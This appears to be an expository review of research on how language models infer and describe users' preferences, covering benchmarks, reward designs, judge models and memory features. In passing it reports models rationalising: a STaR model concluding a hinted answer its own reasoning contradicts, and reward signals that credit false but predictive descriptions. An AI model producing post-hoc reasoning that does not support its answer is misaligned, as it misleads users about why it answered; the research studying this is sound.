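A model can ask about a preference instead of working it out from a log. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models do this. GPT-4o plays a user with up to three hidden preferences, who answers questions truthfully but volunteers nothing. The model under test asks one question per turn, for up to ten turns, and attempts the task after each reply. A judge, also GPT-4o, decides whether the attempt satisfies every preference. Other versions involve summarising a text or guessing an object in a game of 20 Questions.

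In one example, a user who avoids spicy food asked for restaurants in Mumbai. GPT-4o mini asked about cuisine, then the type of restaurant, then dietary restrictions, which revealed the preference. Qwen 2.5 7B asked about regional dishes and festivals, and didn't ask about dietary restrictions until its fifth question. By then the user had told Qwen that they were open to trying a variety of dishes, so someone who read only the first four exchanges might reasonably have described them as an adventurous eater.

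Tsaknakis and colleagues report success rates from 32% to 98%, depending on the task, the topic and the number of preferences. With three preferences, all four models succeeded about 90% of the time on medical questions and 20% to 50% of the time on shopping questions. The 20% figure is below the reported minimum of 32%.

A model can succeed here without discovering the user's preference. It gets a new attempt after every turn, and the conversation ends as soon as one attempt satisfies the judge. A cautious, thorough answer to a medical question may satisfy several preferences that the model never asked about. The test also doesn't penalize false beliefs about the user unless they spoil the answer, though CUPID's precision score would catch them.

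The most common errors came after the model had learned a preference. It neglected the preference later in the conversation or applied it only partly in the answer. When the researchers let the user comment on draft summaries, success rates rose to between 80% and 100%, which makes sense because the user could tell the model what was wrong.

The four models were small or inexpensive even in 2025, so the exact percentages are out of date. The percentages also measure a different ability from reading a log. Once a model asks about dietary restrictions, the simulated user replies with the planted preference almost word for word. Real people may not think of the relevant preference when asked, or may not know how to put it into words.

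### Testing a guess against the user's behaviour

A model that can't ask questions can still check its own guesses. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2024), in *PREDICT*, developed a method for doing this with logs of a user's completed tasks:

1. The model attempts the user's task, following its current list of preferences.
2. It compares its attempt with what the user did. If they differ, it revises the list to explain the difference and tries again, up to three times.
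3. It splits compound preferences into parts. For example, "write as if the events could happen, with emojis" becomes a preference for conditional language and a preference for emojis.
4. It checks each part against other examples from the same user, with scores from −2 for a strong contradiction to +2 for strong support. If the average is below 0.25, it drops that part.

Suppose a user's first email contains emojis (+2) but two others are rather formal (−1 each). The scores average zero, so the model drops the preference for emojis. Splitting the preferences first lets it do this without also dropping the preference for conditional language.

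The researchers tested the method in two simulated settings. In one, users move around a grid and collect objects of the shapes and colours they like. They also pick up objects they don't care about when those are in their path. A model that looks only at what the user collected could mistake these for favourites, which is a small version of the golf problem. The model lists the user's preferences in a fixed format, so the researchers can compare its list directly with the planted one. If a user has four planted preferences and the model lists three, of which two are right, the lists share two of five distinct items, and the score is 0.4.

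In the other setting, GPT-4o simulates users with particular styles of writing emails and summaries. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues report that their method improved on one that copies users' actions by 66.2% in the grid, and on an earlier way of inferring preferences by 41.0% in the writing tasks. These figures don't measure how often the method's descriptions are correct. The main model was GPT-4o, which is now old, but the method doesn't depend on it.

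While designing the writing tasks, the researchers examined an earlier test in which a simulated user edits the assistant's drafts. They found only a weak correlation, below 0.5, between the accuracy of the inferred preferences and the amount of editing. They attributed this to the measures, because the accuracy score didn't distinguish partly correct preferences from fully correct ones, and the amount of editing varied a lot even when the assistant followed exactly the same preferences. The amount of editing in that test was therefore a poor measure of how well an assistant understood its user.

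Checking a preference against several examples protects against drawing a conclusion from one odd event, but it does not help when the log is misleading in the same way every time, as with the golf photos.

### Real people choosing flights

Unlike real travellers, the simulated ones never make mistakes or change their minds, and as many of them want expensive flights as cheap ones. To see how much this matters, Qiu and colleagues recruited 500 people to play the user. Each person first rated how much they cared about each feature, then chose one of three flights in each of five rounds. The instructions asked them to choose in line with their ratings, and they had to think for at least 30 seconds before each choice.

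Even so, their choices matched their own ratings only 60% of the time. This roughly limits how much recovery can help prediction, because a model that knew everyone's ratings perfectly and applied the simulated users' decision rule would still have predicted 40% of the choices wrongly. Some of the mismatches were probably careless mistakes. Others may have occurred because the rule is too simple, since a person might care about price only up to a point, or refuse any flight that leaves at six in the morning.

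All the models, and the Bayesian Assistant, did considerably worse with real users than with simulated ones. The models trained on Bayesian guesses still improved from round to round and consistently beat those trained on true choices. They also beat the Bayesian Assistant, whose version of Bayes' rule gives zero probability to any preference that conflicts with a choice, so one careless click can permanently rule out the user's true preferences. The trained models had learned a less rigid version of the same strategy. In a separate experiment with simulated users who sometimes chose the wrong flight, the trained Gemma did better than the Bayesian Assistant when between 10% and 60% of choices were wrong.

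Surprisingly, the untrained models did well with real people from the start, although they didn't improve as they saw more choices. Qiu and colleagues attribute the good start to most people wanting similar things, such as cheaper flights. To test this, they ran the untrained Gemma on simulated users with the preferences that the real participants had stated. Its accuracy was about 60%, up from 37% with the original simulated users, although the two groups were equally consistent. In *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) describe the untrained models as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

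As with the choices in PRISM, a model can predict most people fairly well without learning anything about them as individuals. The untrained Gemma did worse the more a simulated user's preferences differed from its own assumptions, but the version trained on Bayesian guesses did not. Learning from a log may therefore help only a little with a typical traveller but a lot with someone who prefers a long daytime flight with a stop.

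Another analysis comes closest to testing recovery in real people. The models again learned from each person's actual choices. The researchers then tested them on 100 new sets of flights, counting an answer as correct if it matched the flight that the person's ratings implied. These ratings were not part of the log of choices, and the models never saw them. The untrained Gemma did best before it had seen any choices but got worse as it saw more. By the end, the version trained on Bayesian guesses was the most accurate.

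This suggests that training on simulated users helped the model learn something about what real people said they wanted. But this is a favourable case, because the participants had just rated the same four features that the test used and had agreed to choose accordingly. A real booking log would contain work trips, flights that someone else paid for, and choices made for reasons that no questionnaire had listed.

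### What a win rate measures

*FSPO* (2025) provides the most direct comparison between simulated and real users for written answers. It trains a model on synthetic preferences to adapt its answers to a new person after seeing a few of that person's choices between pairs of answers. Its main measure is the *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the personalised answer to an alternative. If the two were equally good, the win rate would be 50%.

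The reported win rates are 87% with simulated users and 70% with real people. The two rates measure different things, so the 17-percentage-point gap between them is not a measure of how much is lost in moving from simulation to reality.

With simulated users, a language model judges the answers against a written description of the user. The description covers all of the user's tastes, and the judge applies it in much the same way each time. The 87% is also an average over several kinds of task. On one of them, a role-playing test with 1,500 users, the win rate was 82.6%, compared with 63.2% for an untrained model given the same examples in its prompt. This test is probably a fairer comparison for the human study, which used open-ended questions.

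Real participants judged the answers themselves. They first chose between pairs of answers in an app, and the model used these choices as its examples. Later they compared answers written for them with alternatives. People have preferences that their few examples didn't show, and they may choose differently on another day. The lower figure could reflect worse inferences about real people, less consistent judging, or both.

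The 70% is still encouraging, because the training preferences were synthetic and real people liked the results. *FSPO* attributes this to training data in which the invented users were diverse and each user's preferences were consistent with one another. This fits the flight experiments. If the users are too similar, a model can succeed by learning what most of them like. If a user's choices are inconsistent, the earlier ones are little help in predicting the next, so training doesn't push the model to learn from them.

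But participants may choose the personalised answer because it is clearer or more detailed, not because it suits them in particular. Showing them answers the model wrote for another participant would help separate these explanations. If they chose those answers nearly as often, better writing, rather than knowledge of the person, would explain most of the 70%.

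## Predicting choices without describing preferences

Researchers usually count a preference description as good if a judge model that reads it picks the option the user preferred in a held-out choice. Guessing would be right half the time.

A false description of a user's preferences can still predict their choices. When the cheap flight is also the long one, "likes long flights" predicts a thrifty traveller's booking as well as "wants cheap flights" does.

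### How AlignXplore learns to describe users

AlignXplore, a 2025 model with 7 billion parameters, learned to write descriptions from this kind of score. It reads four choices between pairs of replies, writes out its reasoning, and ends with a description of what the user likes and dislikes. The choices come from AlignX, where software, not a person, usually decided which reply a user "preferred". Its developers trained it as follows:

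1. A more capable "teacher" model read a user's four choices, along with a list of qualities that might explain them. It wrote several chains of reasoning, each ending in a description.
2. A judge read each description and chose between two new replies. The developers kept the description only if the judge picked the reply that the user was supposed to prefer.
3. AlignXplore learned to imitate the reasoning and descriptions that passed, using 3,980 cases.
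4. In another 7,000 cases, AlignXplore wrote four descriptions of each user, and reinforcement learning made the successful ones more likely.

The reward for a description is

R = F × 1[J(A) > J(B)]

where J(A) is the probability, according to the judge, that the described user would prefer the designated reply, A, and J(B) is the same for the other reply. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 if it is false. F is 1 if the output follows the required format and 0 if it doesn't. In words, a properly formatted description earns one point if it leads the judge to the right reply, and otherwise it earns nothing.

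The training then subtracts the average reward of the four descriptions from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the four rewards. If two descriptions succeed and two fail, the successes get +1 and the failures get −1. If all four succeed, they all get zero, and the model learns nothing from that case.

A description that predicts a choice by luck gets as much credit as an accurate one. With only two options, even a description of a random stranger should succeed about half the time. This matters less over thousands of cases, because luck averages out. But if the cheap flights in the data were usually slow, the description "likes long flights" would be rewarded repeatedly for a user who actually prefers cheap flights.

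Both kinds of training produced descriptions that helped the judge pick the right reply more often. On 3,000 test cases, the judge was right 57.63% of the time with descriptions by the original model, 61.80% after imitation alone, 62.80% after reinforcement learning alone, and 65.33% after both. After reinforcement learning alone, the descriptions focused on generic qualities such as helpfulness, while the full training made words such as "avoid" and "prioritize" common. The developers reasonably see this as more actionable guidance, but "avoid jargon" is an instruction to a chatbot and only indirectly a claim about a person.

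### Why a stronger judge changes the ranking

The developers also gave the judge AlignX's reference preferences and repeated the test with two larger judges.

| Text given to the judge | Qwen2.5-7B as judge | QwQ-32B as judge | DeepSeek-R1 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's four choices, with no description | 50.33% | 49.03% | 50.12% |
| Description by the original model | 57.63% | 58.70% | 59.61% |
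| Description by AlignXplore | 65.33% | 68.53% | 67.59% |
| Description by DeepSeek-R1 | 70.47% | 73.73% | 74.00% |
| Reference preferences | 64.63% | 74.30% | 78.97% |

With the smallest judge, AlignXplore's descriptions do better than the supposedly correct ones by 21 cases out of 3,000, which could be chance. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, they do worse by 341 cases. If the score measured only how accurately a text described the user, changing the judge shouldn't matter this much.

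Most of what AlignXplore learned is useful to judges other than the one that supplied its rewards, so learning to write for that particular judge is probably not the main explanation. The developers treat the larger judges as a test of transfer, which implies that the small one supplied the rewards. If AlignXplore had learned tricks that worked only on the small judge, its advantage over the original model would shrink with the others. The advantage is 7.7 percentage points with the small judge, 9.8 with QwQ-32B and 8.0 with DeepSeek-R1.

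DeepSeek-R1's descriptions are further evidence against this explanation. Nobody trained DeepSeek-R1 to write for the small judge, but its descriptions still scored almost 6 points higher with that judge than the reference preferences did. The small judge therefore seems to use the reference preferences poorly. The developers similarly warn that an accurate description may not suit the model that reads it.

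In the first row of the table, DeepSeek-R1 was right 50.12% of the time when it judged directly from the four choices, and 74.00% of the time when it judged from a description it had written from those choices. The description contained no new evidence about the user, so the extra 24 points came from working out what the evidence meant and putting it in a usable form.

Mistakes in the reference preferences are probably not the main reason the small judge does badly with them on AlignX. The preferences surely contain some mistakes, since they rely on a language model's ratings of replies. But those mistakes would also hurt a stronger judge, and DeepSeek-R1 did better with the reference preferences than with anything else. On P-SOUPS, which covers only three kinds of preference, the reference preferences beat AlignXplore's descriptions by 15 to 26 points even with the small judge. This suggests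 that the small judge can use simple reference preferences, but that AlignX's, which are drawn from 90 dimensions, are too complicated for it.

The reference preferences may also leak information about the test question, since Li and colleagues built each AlignX user around that question's two replies. A strong judge could use this information better than a weak one, which would explain why changing the judge adds 14 points for the reference preferences but only 2 for AlignXplore's descriptions.

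The last explanation, combined with the small judge's difficulty in using the references, fits the figures best. If it is right, the 11-point gap with DeepSeek-R1 doesn't measure how badly AlignXplore misunderstands users, because some of the missing information was never in their four choices. The near-tie with the small judge also doesn't show that AlignXplore recovered the users' preferences.

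### Reversing the preferences

A model could also score well by describing tastes that most users share. To check for this, the developers reversed every choice in both the histories and the test questions. A user who had preferred blunt replies to gentle ones now preferred gentle ones.

If a model ignored the history and wrote "likes polite, detailed answers" about everyone, the judge would pick the same replies before and after the reversal. Every right answer would become wrong and vice versa, so the two scores would average exactly 50%.

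AlignXplore scored 65.33% before the reversal and 62.13% after it, an average of 63.7%. Its descriptions therefore depend on what each user chose. An untrained Qwen2.5-7B fell from 56.33% to 47.27%, an average of 51.8%, so most of its apparent success came from assumptions about what people in general like. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 70.47% to 61.53%. Its average of 66.0% is still the highest of the three, but its lead over AlignXplore is smaller than it was before the reversal.

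The reversal test can't rule out a false description that changes with the history. If cheap flights are always slow, a model that wrongly writes "likes long flights" about a user who wants cheap ones will write "likes short flights" after the reversal, and it will predict the choices just as well. The test also reverses each AlignX history together with its test question, so the match between them remains.

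### When the best description depends on the reader

AlignXplore+, the model by Liu and colleagues that updates its summary as new behaviour comes in, was trained on more elaborate synthetic data. A language model sees the early part of a user's history and two options the user faced later, but isn't told which one the user chose. It then writes a summary of the preferences relevant to that decision. The researchers keep the summary if another model can use it to predict the choice. A language model then merges each user's remaining summaries into one, which has to lead to correct predictions for most of the choices.

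Hiding the choice prevents the writer from copying it, but the filter can still select summaries using information that isn't in the history. Suppose a history reveals nothing about humour, and the later choice is between a funny answer and a serious one. The writer may guess in some summaries that the user likes jokes, and in others that the user doesn't. The filter keeps the guess that matches the choice, so AlignXplore+ trains on a claim that the history doesn't support.

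The resulting descriptions work with different judge models. On AlignX they scored 75.03% with the usual judge, Qwen3-8B, compared with 66.60% for AlignXplore's. They scored 73.90% with Qwen2.5-7B and 69.90% with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. But they depend heavily on the rejected options in users' histories. When the researchers removed those options, the score with Qwen3-8B fell to 63.76%.

*Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AlignXAda, which rewrites a user's general profile for a particular task. In the paper's opening example, a user's question relates to an old college injury, and GPT-5 gives a worse answer when the profile also mentions the user's "community-oriented approach". To avoid such distractions, a language model writes instructions for shortening profiles, tests them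 on 20 examples from the task, and revises them over several rounds. AlignXAda then uses the version that did best on a separate set of examples.

The researchers tested 13 tasks with three downstream models, for 39 combinations. The rewritten profiles did better than the full ones in 33 of them. Across all 39, they scored an average of 3.82 points higher while keeping only 22.8% of the text. The effect varied with the model that read the profile. For professional emails, rewriting improved DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy by 12.50 points but lowered Qwen3-8B's by 1.50 and GPT-5-mini's by 0.67. For knowledge questions, Qwen3-8B gained 2.81 points and GPT-5-mini lost 1.58. The smaller changes may be noise, but the researchers conclude that the best representation of a user's preferences depends on both the task and the model.

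The prediction score can't measure whether a description is true, because it can rank two descriptions one way for one model and the opposite way for another. Whether a user is vegetarian doesn't depend on which model reads their profile. The descriptions could still all be true, since different models may need different summaries of the same facts, just as a doctor writes differently to a patient and to a surgeon. An audit of AlignXAda supports this explanation, since the original profiles backed up 97.5% of the claims in the rewritten ones.

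The audit also found that the original profiles contained only 34.0% of the preference evidence that the test questions relied on. The rewritten profiles kept 83.3% of that evidence. Most of the missing preferences were therefore lost, or never found, when a model first summarised the user's history, before the rewrite.

POPI, the method by Chen and colleagues in which one model summarises a user and another writes the answers, provides a more extreme case. Chen and colleagues show mathematically that their training objective has two parts:

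loss = generator's error − information in the summary + a constant

Here "information" means how much the summary reduces uncertainty about which answer the user preferred, beyond what the question already reveals. A false summary, such as "likes long flights", can therefore contain as much information as a true one, such as "wants cheap flights". Chen and colleagues also note that the objective doesn't rule out summaries tailored to the generator used in training.

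Normally they train the summarising model first, with the generator fixed. In one experiment they instead trained the two in alternation, so that each could adapt to the other. The summaries grew from about 223 tokens (word fragments) to about 2,048. Answers based on them beat unpersonalised ones 54.63% of the time with the generator that had adapted to them, but only 16.98% of the time with the original generator. Some of this drop may come from a small model's difficulty with long text, but these summaries were clearly a poor way to describe the user to another model.

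Freezing the generator first largely avoids the problem. On a test in which users want explanations at one of five educational levels, eight other models' answers written with the summaries beat their unpersonalised answers 71% of the time on average. The summary for a user with a child persona mentioned "child-centric language and simple definitions", which recovers the planted preference. On a role-playing test with more complicated users, the average was only 53%, and Claude 4 Sonnet did worse with the summaries. When the only evidence was AlignX users' choices between replies, POPI's accuracy was 50.22%, or about chance. All of these users were synthetic.

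### Predicting what real people chose

Real people's choices provide a harder test. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) used choices by 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots, and 723 participants in PRISM. It included only comparisons on which five judge models tended to disagree, which made the choices harder to predict than ordinary ones.

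Their method also has a language model guess which answer a user preferred and why, and discards the reasoning when the guess is wrong. It repeats this with different sets of the user's choices and keeps the reasoning that best predicts some of the user's other choices. The model then writes a persona from this reasoning. Finally, the method selects some of the user's past choices to show the judge as examples.

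The results with the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, suggest that the examples were more useful than the persona:

| Information given to the judge | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 56.69% | 54.35% |
| Persona only | 53.70% | 53.84% |
| Past choices only | 61.97% | 57.76% |
| Persona and past choices | 61.97% | 56.99% |

The persona didn't help, either alone or when added to the past choices. Personas did better with a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, when it wrote them using instructions the larger model had developed. The margins of error on Chatbot Arena are about 4 points, so small differences there mean little. A model trained on many people's choices, with no information about the individual user, did better than any of these methods, at 71.48% and 63.50%.

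PRISM also allows the personas to be checked against participants' own statements, as well as their choices. Before using the chatbots, participants wrote a sentence or two about what they most wanted from one. Ryan and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to judge whether each persona and statement seemed to come from the same person. For the 70B model's personas, it classified 56.1% of the true pairs as coming from the same person, compared with 46% to 47% of random pairs.

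So the personas contained some information about what people said they wanted, even though they didn't improve the predictions. This is the reverse of the flight example, in which a false description predicts well. But the advantage over random pairs is only about 10 points, and the high rate of false matches suggests that many personas were vague enough to fit almost anyone.

Liu and colleagues' tests of AlignXplore+ on real-world logs also give reason to doubt that descriptions are the best way to predict choices. They compared it with TALLRec, a recommendation method that reads the user's history directly. TALLRec was right about 81.96% of news choices, while the judge using AlignXplore+'s descriptions scored 71.36%. The figures were 94.91% and 86.39% for books, and 97.90% and 75.80% for films. The descriptions did better on most of the tests that involved chatbot answers, but they left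 out a lot of information useful for predicting what real people would read or watch.

### When prediction is enough

For many products, predicting users' choices may be enough. If a music app would always play the right songs either way, it makes little difference whether it describes the listener as a fan of the singer or of the drummer. Predictions are also much easier to check than claims about someone's true preferences.

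This is a good argument for judging a recommender by its predictions, but a weaker one for judging descriptions that way, because a company that only wants to predict clicks may do better without descriptions. The main advantages of a text description are that it can move between services and that people can read and correct it, and its accuracy matters most for those uses.

A description that predicts well in familiar situations can fail in new ones. "Likes long flights" works until an airline introduces a cheap, fast flight. Liu and colleagues tested a large change of situation, using descriptions from one kind of log to predict choices in another. Descriptions based on AlignX conversations correctly predicted 74.90% of news choices, but descriptions based on news reading correctly predicted only 51.10% of choices between replies. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to news clicks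 revealing little. They had to construct the test's users from existing datasets, so the results are only a rough guide to how well a description of a real person based on one app would predict their choices in another.

A description that the user sees also needs to be true, not just predictive. A traveller who reads "you like long flights" may reasonably delete it. If the system recommended cheap flights only because of that sentence, correcting the mistake will make the recommendations worse. A true description would let the user change one preference without accidentally removing another.

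The other difficult case is a user who wants to change, such as the person who deleted a short-video app and then reinstalled it. "Loves short videos" will predict what they do next evening better than "wants to spend less time on short videos". If the app acts on the first description, it will recommend more videos, the person will probably watch some of them, and the description will predict their choices well again. The person might endorse the second description on reflection, but training on held-out choices would favour it only once they had already cut down.

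## Plausible explanations that the log does not support

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to translate one letter from French, and a model writes a description of the user. "Needed help with Spanish" is a factual error that anyone can find by reading the log. "Is learning French" is an overgeneralisation, because the request is some evidence for it but people want letters translated for many other reasons. "May be learning French, judging by one request" is an honest guess, because it shows how thin the evidence is. "Wanted the translation out of a love of other cultures" is a *rationalisation*, an explanation that sounds plausible but either isn't supported by the evidence or isn't what produced the behaviour.

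Whether an explanation is true is a separate question from whether the log supports it. The golf photos reasonably supported "loves golf", but the parent went to the course for another reason. The person with the French letter may love other cultures, in which case the model guessed correctly without evidence.

### People's reports of their own reasons

People rationalise too. The best-known evidence is in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977). In one experiment, shoppers chose the best-quality pair from a row of four pairs of nylon stockings and explained their choice. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all said no when the researchers asked whether it could have mattered.

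In another experiment, people memorised pairs of words. Those who had learned "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to name Tide when the researchers asked them for a detergent. They said they chose Tide because it was the best-known brand, or because they liked the box. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe what caused their choice, so they name a plausible cause. Observers who only heard about a situation often guessed the same reasons that the participants gave.

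A language model that explains a user's behaviour is in much the same position as those observers. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, the model's explanation can match the user's own and still be wrong, because both may come from the same general beliefs about why people do things.

Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, dispute this reading of the stocking experiment. They suggest that shoppers compared the pairs for quality from left to right, and that this order affected their judgments. If so, shoppers who cited quality accurately reported what they were judging, even though they didn't know why the last pair seemed better. This criticism is fair, and it suggests that people's reasons deserve more trust than the experiment is often taken to show. But a description such as "prefers a finer knit" would still be wrong, since every pair had the same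 knit.

### Reasoning towards a known answer

In machine learning, "rationalization" is also the name of a training technique. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, introduced it to teach a model to reason without thousands of human-written examples:

1. The model answers a set of questions and writes out its reasoning each time.
2. The researchers keep the reasoning that led to right answers.
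3. For the other questions, they show the model the right answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it.
4. They remove the hint and train the model on everything they kept, as if it had found all the reasoning unaided. Then they repeat the process.

The third step is rationalization. On a test of common sense with five options per question, a small model scored 60.0% after training on answers alone, 68.8% with the method but without rationalization, and 72.5% with the full method.

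Working backwards is reasonable for a sum, because faulty working rarely ends in the right total, but it is riskier with everyday questions. One question asks where Billy might have waited for his wife to arrive from France, and the official answer is a train station. In an experiment that left some hints in the training data, the model learned to agree with the hint whatever its reasoning implied. It wrote that people wait for flights at airports, then concluded that Billy was at a train station.

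People may not notice where an explanation came from. Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 crowdworkers to rank explanations of the same answers, and the crowdworkers were 74% more likely to prefer the trained model's explanations to human-written ones. The researchers don't conclude from this that the model reasons as well as people, because many of the human explanations were careless, and one sentence about rivers appeared more than 400 times in the dataset. They also warn that a model could choose an answer immediately and then justify it.

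Developers now use similar methods to explain what real people did. *Shop-R1* (2025) trains models to imitate online shoppers. It shows a model what a customer was looking at and what they did next, and asks for the customer's reason. If the customer closed the window, the prompt says they hadn't found anything they wanted, even if they left because their phone rang.

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write reasons for 230,965 actions by Amazon shoppers. The paper gives the example of someone who filters clothes by rating because they want something comfortable. The click suggests that the shopper wanted highly rated clothes, but it doesn't show that they wanted comfort.

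Adding the written reasons to the training data raised a small Qwen model's score for predicting shoppers' next actions only slightly, from 16.67% to 17.26%. Its score for predicting whether a session would end in a purchase rose more, from 26.92 to 33.86 out of 100. Lu and colleagues state that the reasons are meant to improve predictions, not to reproduce how the shoppers thought. They recommend recordings of people thinking aloud for studying why shoppers act as they do.

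*Recon* (2026) tries to select better reasons by keeping those that help predict a user's behaviour. In its example, "I like orange juice" explains an action better than "I was feeling thirsty" because it is more direct. The first reason is also more useful for predicting the next order, but someone who picked orange juice because the shop had run out of apple juice would have given neither.

### How a filter can keep empty stories

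A filter that keeps successful explanations works best when bad explanations rarely succeed. A guess is right 20% of the time on the five-option test but half the time when there are only two options. Zelikman and colleagues warn that two-option tasks "yield many poor rationales".

Some arithmetic illustrates the problem. Suppose a model writes "appreciates quality" about a user, which tells a judge model nothing about which of two answers the user chose. The judge has to guess, so the description passes a one-choice check with probability 1/2. If the model writes four uninformative descriptions and the judge guesses separately for each, the probability that at least one passes is

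1 − (1/2)⁴ = 15/16, or about 94%

If each description instead has to predict ten independent choices, an uninformative one passes with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The probability that at least one of four such descriptions passes is about 0.4%.

This stricter rule also rejects most good descriptions, because real users don't always choose consistently. A description that predicts 80% of a user's choices would get all ten right only 11% of the time. It is better to use more choices and allow some mistakes:

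| To pass, a description must predict | One uninformative description passes | At least one of four passes | A description that is right 80% of the time passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 choice out of 1 | 50% | 94% | 80% |
| 10 out of 10 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 11% |
| At least 8 out of 10 | 5% | 20% | 68% |
| At least 15 out of 20 | 2% | 8% | 80% |

If half of a model's descriptions are uninformative and the other half are right 80% of the time, about 38% of the descriptions that pass a one-choice check will be uninformative. With the 20-choice rule, about 2.5% will be. AlignXplore filters with a one-choice check, so its training examples could well include many uninformative descriptions.

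These figures are an illustration, not an estimate for any real system. Four descriptions by the same model may be nearly identical and so tend to pass or fail together. But Zelikman and colleagues observed a similar effect when they let their model try more varied reasoning. The model reached more correct answers through incorrect reasoning, and training on those examples made it worse.

Using more choices removes lucky guesses, but not false descriptions that predict well, such as "likes long flights" when every cheap flight is slow.

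### Unsupported claims about real chatbot users

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) measured how often people reject a model's claims about users. The study used conversations from 47 real users in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 30 simulated users in three synthetic datasets, including CUPID. Llama 3.3 70B listed attributes of each user, such as "prefers bullet points" or "is a Java developer". Three annotators read the conversations and marked each of 1,983 attributes as making sense, possibly making sense, or not making sense.

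The annotators judged an additional 22% of the attributes from real conversations problematic, compared with those from synthetic ones. This is probably because the synthetic conversations were written to reveal preferences, whereas most people talk to a chatbot to get something done.

The instructions to Llama also encouraged weak claims. The researchers asked for as many attributes as possible and kept any with a stated confidence of at least 0.4, although the instructions defined 0.3 to 0.59 as weakly implied or uncertain. A more cautious prompt might have produced fewer bad attributes, but it wouldn't necessarily have closed the gap, since Llama did better on the synthetic conversations with the same prompt.

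To find out what had gone wrong, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify 1,225 attributes that annotators had doubted or rejected:

- **Overgeneralisation (53.9%).** Llama turned narrow evidence into a lasting trait, such as "is learning French" from one translation request.
- **Missing evidence (20.3%).** The part of the conversation that the annotators saw did not support the attribute.
- **Task content mistaken for facts about the user (16.1%).** For example, Llama concluded that a user had five years of marketing experience because a fictional cover letter said so.

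Most of the rest described only the task at hand and made little sense as facts about a person. The percentages cover both real and synthetic conversations, although about 70% of the attributes came from real ones.

These categories are also based on reasons that GPT-5.4 inferred, not reasons the annotators gave. GPT-5.4 saw each verdict and inferred the most likely reason for it. The examples are convincing, and overgeneralisation is probably common, but the exact percentages are less reliable than the annotators' verdicts.

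The annotators were also not the users, so they could judge whether a conversation supported an attribute such as "is learning French", but not whether the attribute was true. They may have rejected some true attributes and accepted some false ones. They also often disagreed with each other, and their agreement score was 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Still, the annotators' judgements were consistent enough to train a useful *verifier*, a small model that flags doubtful attributes. It caught 93% of the problematic attributes in the test data, and 59% of the attributes it flagged were problematic. GPT-5.4, given the same instructions as the annotators, caught only 48%. With a prompt that described the common errors, it caught 97% but also flagged more good attributes.

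In a small trial with 250 attributes, the researchers had the extracting model revise or remove the flagged ones. The share that people accepted rose from 58% to more than 90%. This is a large gain from a simple step, though a model can make a claim more acceptable by making it less informative. For example, "Once asked for a French translation" is hard to reject but of little use to an assistant.

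### Finding a use for every attribute

Zhang and colleagues found a related problem when models decided which attributes mattered for a new request. Human annotators marked about 20% of attributes as relevant, while the five language models marked 40% to 60%. The models agreed with each other more than the annotators did, so their agreement would have been a misleading sign that they were right.

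In one case, the request was to explain the difference between a mode and a scale in music, and the attribute was that the user is creative. A small Qwen model labelled the attribute relevant, with the explanation that a creative person might appreciate more examples. After training on the annotators' judgements, its explanation was that a basic definition should stay the same whoever asks. The untrained model's argument isn't absurd, but a model could make a similar one for almost any attribute and request. The instructions may have encouraged such arguments, since they counted an attribute as relevant if it would change the answer in any way, but the annotators followed the same criteria and were much more selective.

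Judge models also rated the finished personalised answers higher than human annotators did. Annotators compared answers that used a relevant attribute with generic ones, on a scale where 3 means no preference and 5 means a strong preference for the personalised answer. Their average was 3.18, while the five judge models averaged between 3.41 and 4.02. In 54.6% of cases, annotators rated the personalised answer no better than the generic one. The judges' scores correlated only weakly with the human ratings, with correlations between 0.11 and 0.38.

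Some judges rewarded answers for openly mentioning the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning". The annotators barely cared about this. The models that mentioned user attributes most often in their own answers also tended to reward such mentions most as judges, but five models are too few to establish a general rule. Throughout the study, the annotators judged on behalf of someone else. Actual users might have valued these mentions more or found them more intrusive.

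### What ChatGPT remembered about its users

The memories that Dash and colleagues collected from ChatGPT users had better support. GPT-4o compared each of the 2,050 memories with the user's earlier messages and memories. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Two of the researchers checked 50 memories and agreed with GPT-4o about 94% of the time. Some of the low ratings were too low because the evidence was in uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't access.

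Even so, the two lowest categories contain about 185 memories from 65 people, or nearly three per person. One user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana". This is a sensible guess, probably true of most people who make the request, but the user might have been making a playlist for a friend. The memory doesn't record that it is a guess.

Dash and colleagues also report that, on average, 84% of the text in a memory overlapped with the user's history, which they treat as a sign that the memories represent the conversations faithfully. But overlap is weak evidence that the history supports a memory. The request for bands contains both "Nirvana" and "like", so it overlaps with a memory that the user likes Nirvana, even though "like" in the request means "similar to".

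The history in this comparison also included earlier memories, so one mistaken memory could appear to support another. When the history included only the user's messages from the same conversation, the overlap fell to 63%. GPT-4o's average rating fell much less, from 4.25 to 4.11 out of 5, so this circularity probably had little effect on its judgments.

ChatGPT's memories may look better than Llama's attributes partly because ChatGPT was more selective. It stored about one memory for every 11 messages, while Llama was told to list everything it could. The studies also used different raters and standards, so their error rates aren't directly comparable.

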